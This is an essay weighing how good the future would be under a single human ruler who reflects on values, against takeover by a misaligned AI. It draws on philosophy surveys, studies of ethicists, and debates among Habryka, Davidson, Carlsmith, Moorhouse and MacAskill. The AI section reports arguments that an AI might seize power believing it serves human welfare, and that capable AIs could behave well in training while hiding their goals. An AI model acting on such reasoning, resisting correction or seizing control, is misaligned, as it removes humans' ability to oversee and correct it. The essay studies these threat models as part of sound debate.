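Imagine a philosopher who will live under a ruler chosen at random from the people who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The agreement index was about 0.34 for moral theory, 0.50 for well-being and 0.39 for eating animals. If people's answers to the three questions are independent, the chance that she and the ruler agree on all of them is

0.34 × 0.50 × 0.39 ≈ 0.07

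The answers aren't independent, and correlation usually makes full agreement more likely. Suppose two questions each split a group in half. If the answers are unrelated, two people agree on both a quarter of the time. If everyone who says yes to one question also says yes to the other, two people agree on both half the time. So the philosopher's chance of fully agreeing with the ruler may be well above 7%, though it can't exceed 34%, her chance of agreeing with the ruler on moral theory alone.

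These are also current opinions, which are only a stand-in for the views people would reach after long reflection. The philosopher and the ruler might disagree today and agree after a century of thought, or they might both favour an objective list theory today and later discover that they want quite different things on the list. Even if the ruler shares the philosopher's views, both could be wrong.

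### What trust depends on

We can put the steps together in a formula. Let c be the chance that reflection converges on good values, s the chance that a ruler lands on good values if it doesn't, and m the chance that the ruler acts on the result. For a ruler who reflects well, the chance of a good outcome is

m(c + (1 − c)s)

The table sets s at 7%, borrowing the figure above as a rough guess.

| Chance that reflection converges on good values (c) | m = 20% | m = 50% | m = 90% |
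|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% | 48% |
| 90% | 18% | 45% | 82% |

Trust depends mostly on c and m. With c at 20% and m at 50%, cutting s from 7% to 1% lowers the result only from 13% to 10%. But s would matter a great deal if a wide range of values were good enough, since raising s to 50% would raise the result to 30%.

The two people imagined at the end of the last section finished with probabilities of convergence between 3% and a little over a quarter, and people could also converge on bad values, so c should be no higher than that for them. (Those estimates already allowed for people who learn a moral truth without being moved by it, so combining them with a very low m would count part of the problem twice.)

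The formula also uses the same m whether or not reflection converges, which may be too generous. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the correct moral view would seem alien to most people, a ruler who discovered it might be less likely to act on it than one whose reflection led him to a more comfortable view.

### Whether a ruler would reflect

Habryka (2026) gives an unusually direct defence of trusting rulers in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and one person's CEV is roughly the endpoint of their reflection. Habryka thinks that Putin has done terrible things, but that his endpoint would probably still be a world full of flourishing people, because even dictators have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty that they share with most other humans.

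This claim is about where a ruler would end up after reflecting, and several of Habryka's readers doubted that he would get that far. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people dislike changing their minds, and that a ruler might ignore an AI that told him something strange or implied that he was a bad person. Habryka answered that a competent ruler knows the value of intelligence and doesn't want to die, so over centuries he would probably make himself much wiser. But another reader pointed out that someone can become far more intelligent and better informed without examining his values, and might even use his intelligence to keep those values from changing.

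Even a ruler who wanted moral advice could choose his own adviser. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with politicians, who pick advisers that broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry out a programme, not whether it is a mistake. A ruler could let his AI reflect indefinitely but forbid it to question his religion or the priority of his own nation. He might end up with an extremely sophisticated version of the views he started with.

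### Whether he would act on the result

Suppose Alice wants to help the poor. She might want this because she thinks it's the best thing she can do, in which case she would change course if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to help the poor whether or not it's the best thing she can do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people are more like the second Alice, in that they like various things, including their own power, and want more of them. A ruler like that might have no use for an AI's conclusion about what is best.

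Ethics professors are an obvious group to check, since they have reflected on morality more than most people and have had many chances to act on their conclusions. The study by Schwitzgebel and Rust that found ethicists condemning meat but still eating it also covered voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, and giving to charity. Ethicists held stricter views on some of these matters, but they did not behave clearly better on any of them than both other philosophers and professors in other departments.

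In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2019), Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got the same result on nearly every issue. The exception was meat, where the ethicists held stricter views and also reported better behaviour.

An experiment with students was a little more encouraging. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving, then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% among the others.

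So moral argument can change what people do, at least when the change is as small as ordering a different lunch. A ruler might have to give up far more to do good. But a ruler with advanced AI would be so rich that he might not miss what he gave up.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument. As people get richer, they will spend more on whichever desires take longest to satisfy. But those desires needn't be altruistic. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to himself. Today there is very little correlation between how rich people are and what share of their money they give away, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative. This is weak evidence about a future ruler, who would be vastly richer than any living billionaire, but it doesn't support the optimists' view.

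### Who becomes a sole ruler

People who gain total power are unlikely to be typical, so it is too optimistic to treat a ruler as someone chosen at random from a survey of philosophers. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that someone willing to seize control of the world is more likely than average to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. People vary enormously in how kind they are, so even moderate selection for these traits could produce a ruler much worse than the average person.

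A reader of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when nothing is putting pressure on them, and that a ruler has about a 10% chance of being such a person. For both guesses to be right, these people would have to be about eleven times as likely as anyone else to end up in charge.

One person in that discussion doubted that the climb to power favours sadists. Rising politicians may have to hurt people, but those who enjoy it won't necessarily do best, just as baseball players have to run but someone who loves running would be better off in athletics. A politician who was cruel for fun would waste resources and lose allies. This seems right about how people win power, but less so about who seeks it. The same person agreed that sadists may seek powerful positions as an outlet.

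Habryka also argues that dictators do much of what they do because they have to. To stay in power they must buy off cronies and crush rivals, even if they would rather not. A ruler whom nobody could remove would not need to do either, and Davidson agrees that such a ruler might behave better. One of Habryka's critics answered that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. But Stalin never stopped worrying about rivals, so his case is weak evidence about a ruler who had none.

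Hereditary rulers may be a better comparison, because they didn't have to fight their way to power. The reader who gave the 10% estimate looked at some who had lived fairly free of pressure, and thought that about half had ruled well. In that reader's view, the rest had mostly served the nobles around them and ignored everyone else. This was an impression, not a systematic study, but such neglect may be a more likely failing than sadism. Thane Ruthenis, another critic of Habryka, suggested that a selfish ruler might keep nearly all the universe's resources in storage to prolong his own life, and allow only a small society around him.

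### How much small differences could cost

A ruler who is neither cruel nor selfish could still create a future that most other people would consider a waste. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could make the whole future worthless. If people lost their capacity for boredom, for instance, they might replay a single perfect experience forever. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the same danger exists between one human and another. He has friends who see nothing wrong with endless repetition, or with perfect experiences inside a machine. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says, these friends would ruin the future by his standards as thoroughly as an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

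Whether a small difference does much harm depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. A ruler gets nine of them perfect and ignores the tenth, which scores 0. His subjects lose a tenth of the future's possible value if that value is the average of the scores, but all of it if the scores are multiplied together.

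Carlsmith also describes a more general argument, similar to Forethought's about the hedonist and the preference theorist. A ruler with the technology to rearrange whole galaxies can search a vast range of possibilities, and the option he ranks highest may be nothing special by anyone else's values. Carlsmith contrasts the classical utilitarian with the negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering. Although they think in similar ways and may well know each other, with enough power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would empty it.

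Carlsmith says that this argument isn't airtight, and a simple model shows why. Suppose Ben and Clara each score an enormous number of possible futures, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then Clara's score for Ben's favourite future will, on average, be about 90% as far above her average score as her score for her own favourite is. Considering more futures doesn't change that percentage. Clara loses almost everything only if their scores diverge sharply among the futures they rate highest, for example because nearly all the value lies in one kind of experience and they disagree about which.

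Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, offers a comparison that favours the optimists. One could call human faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Likewise, a human ruler would be unlikely to forget friendship or variety altogether. He might still give them weights that other people found badly wrong, and nobody knows how much harm that would do.

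#### Tolerant and easily satisfied values

All this assumes a ruler who wants to shape everything. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, points out that human values also include views about how to treat people whose values differ from ours. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this pointless, but most would consider it none of their business. A ruler who felt the same way about his subjects would leave them room to pursue their own idea of a good life, and they would lose much less under his rule.

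Not every moral view is tolerant in this way. A strict utilitarian ruler would see each garden full of paperclips as a missed chance to produce happiness. Carlsmith himself thinks tolerance should have limits, since nobody should be free to torture people in their own garden. He also admits that it's often hard to say what belongs to whom.

How much room people need depends on what they want. If a ruler kept 99% of the universe and left 1% to everyone else, somebody who hoped for a happy society on a few thousand planets would still have nearly everything she wanted, but somebody who thought that twice as many happy lives would always be twice as good would have lost 99% of what was possible. If most people's values are easily satisfied, then many different rulers could produce a future that most people would call good, and s in the formula would be much higher than 7%. However, this reply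 requires the ruler to stay tolerant, because nobody could stop him if he changed his mind and took back the remaining 1%.

### Whether rule by AI would be better

Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would be less bad than a takeover by a human. In January 2025, he argued that AI models were already more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, and ordinary life still rewards them, whereas developers can watch an AI far more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He also thinks AIs are less likely than humans to be sadistic or to want revenge.

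Davidson compares humans who would seize power with AIs that would, not average humans with average AIs. An AI takeover would show that something had gone badly wrong in training, but he thinks it would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction. It would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values, since an AI could care about human welfare and take over for that reason.

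He expected much more of later models' training to consist of automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. AIs trained this way might care mainly about finishing tasks efficiently, and might waste large parts of the future by human standards.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made this his main objection in the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it is hard, and he expected training that rewards outcomes to make it hard. Others argued that capable AIs would behave well in training whatever their goals were, so we could learn little from that behaviour about what they would do with total power.

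Another objection in that discussion was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human dictator to kill everyone. Even tyrants usually want other people around to love or fear them, and as long as people exist, things might get better. Someone replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation. A dictator with advanced AI wouldn't need it, and might prefer to replace his subjects with artificial companions who were funnier and more obedient.

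Habryka thinks that what even a dictator would arrive at through reflection would be far better than what today's AI models would arrive at if they reflected without human supervision. He was more than 90% confident that Putin would not want to terrorise people on a scale that outweighed the good in the world he created. Ruthenis thought the expected result of Putin controlling advanced AI was worse than extinction. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh suffering against happiness, since some of Habryka's critics would prefer no future at all to a wonderful one in which somebody is tortured for ever.

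The lack of convergence among philosophers lowers the value we should expect from a human ruler, but it gives us no reason to expect more from an AI, so it doesn't settle this debate. The table gives invented values for three possibilities that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, on a scale where 100 is the best possible future.

| What reflection does | Human ruler | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no minds converge | 5 | 1 |
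| Humans converge with one another but not with AIs | 50 | 1 |
| Humans, AIs and other minds broadly converge | 50 | 50 |

If the three possibilities are equally likely, the human ruler is worth 35 on average and the AI about 17. If someone is persuaded by the disagreement among philosophers to give the first possibility 80%, the second 5% and the third 15%, the human ruler's average value falls to 14 and the AI's to about 8. The gap between them narrows, but the human ruler is still worth more.

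We could put the AI ahead only if we had a separate reason to think well of its values. If training had left it with fairly decent values despite the failure that led it to take over, so that it was worth 10 in the first two rows, its average would be 16 and it would narrowly win. The comparison therefore depends on how well training works and what kind of person would seize power, and surveys of philosophers provide no evidence about either. Bentham's Bulldog would also hand control to AIs, but only to trustworthy ones, which is very different from letting a misaligned AI win.

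### Keeping several parties in power

Nobody has to choose between a human dictator and an AI one. Carlsmith argues that people have lived together peacefully partly because laws, rivals and elections prevent any of them from remaking the world, not because they all had the same values. These limits mean that nobody has to find out what the others would do with total power.

The formula can show what changes when more people share power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that reflection converges on good values, a 7% chance that a ruler reaches them if it doesn't, and a 50% chance that a ruler acts on the result. A single ruler then has a 13% chance of acting on good values. Now suppose ten people with independent characters share power equally. If reflection converges on good values, at least one of them will almost certainly act on those values. If it doesn't, each has a 3.5% chance of reaching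 good values and acting on them, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%. The chance that at least one of the ten acts on good values is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30, or about 44%.

On average, though, people with good values would still hold only 13% of the power, because sharing power doesn't improve anyone's values. Sharing mainly helps people who would be content with a modest share of the future, because they become much less likely to get nothing. People who want as much of the universe as possible gain less, unless the parties can persuade one another or strike bargains. Ten members of one ruling clique would also be much more alike than the calculation assumes.

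MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1% as good as it could be. He now says 5 to 10%, partly because of the possibility of such bargains. He and Moorhouse list concentrated power as one of the main things that could prevent bargains from working, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

Shared power also makes it easier to discover mistakes. Anderson's history of abolition suggests that slaveholders' errors were exposed largely because slaves could escape, rebel and publish books. A ruler with AI soldiers and AI censors could prevent people who were suffering from doing any of these things, and could go on believing that they were content.

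Keeping decisions reversible helps for a similar reason. If philosophers are at an early stage of reflection, their successors will know things nobody knows now, but that knowledge will be useless if a ruler has already irreversibly decided what to do with the galaxies. Death used to limit even the worst reigns, but a ruler with advanced medicine, or with an AI built to enforce his wishes forever, might have no successor.

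But there is a serious argument for a sole ruler, who would have nobody to threaten. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about threats between parties who share power. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. On moral views that give suffering extra weight, a few threats carried out on a large scale could outweigh most of the good in the future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure the parties could agree on a legal system to prevent such threats.

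Divided power can also fail in less dramatic ways. A majority might ban something that a minority values above everything else. Competition might lead to a future that nobody chose. Carlsmith notes that having many parties is not much better than having one if none of them cares about anything good. Reversibility also has a drawback, because people who can undo a bad decision can also undo a good one, such as a ban on slavery.

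These are good reasons to want firm rules against threats and cruelty, which parties with different values could jointly enforce. They're weaker reasons to want a single ruler, who could do the same harm with no one to stop him. Parties who share power can also hand it to one person later, if they find somebody they all trust, whereas people who have given all their power to one ruler can't count on getting it back.

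There are two objections to the more selfish lesson that, if nobody else's reflection can be trusted, perhaps each of us should try to become the ruler. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that a person can't trust even her own future self, because reading a book might slightly change her values. Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection is practical. Suppose minds don't converge, and the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as good by someone's standards as it would be if she controlled everything. If she spent her life seeking power and ended up with a hundred times as much, she might raise that to a millionth. They think she should act mainly on the assumption that minds do broadly converge, because then the future is worth far more and ordinary efforts to improve it would accomplish more than her pursuit of power could.
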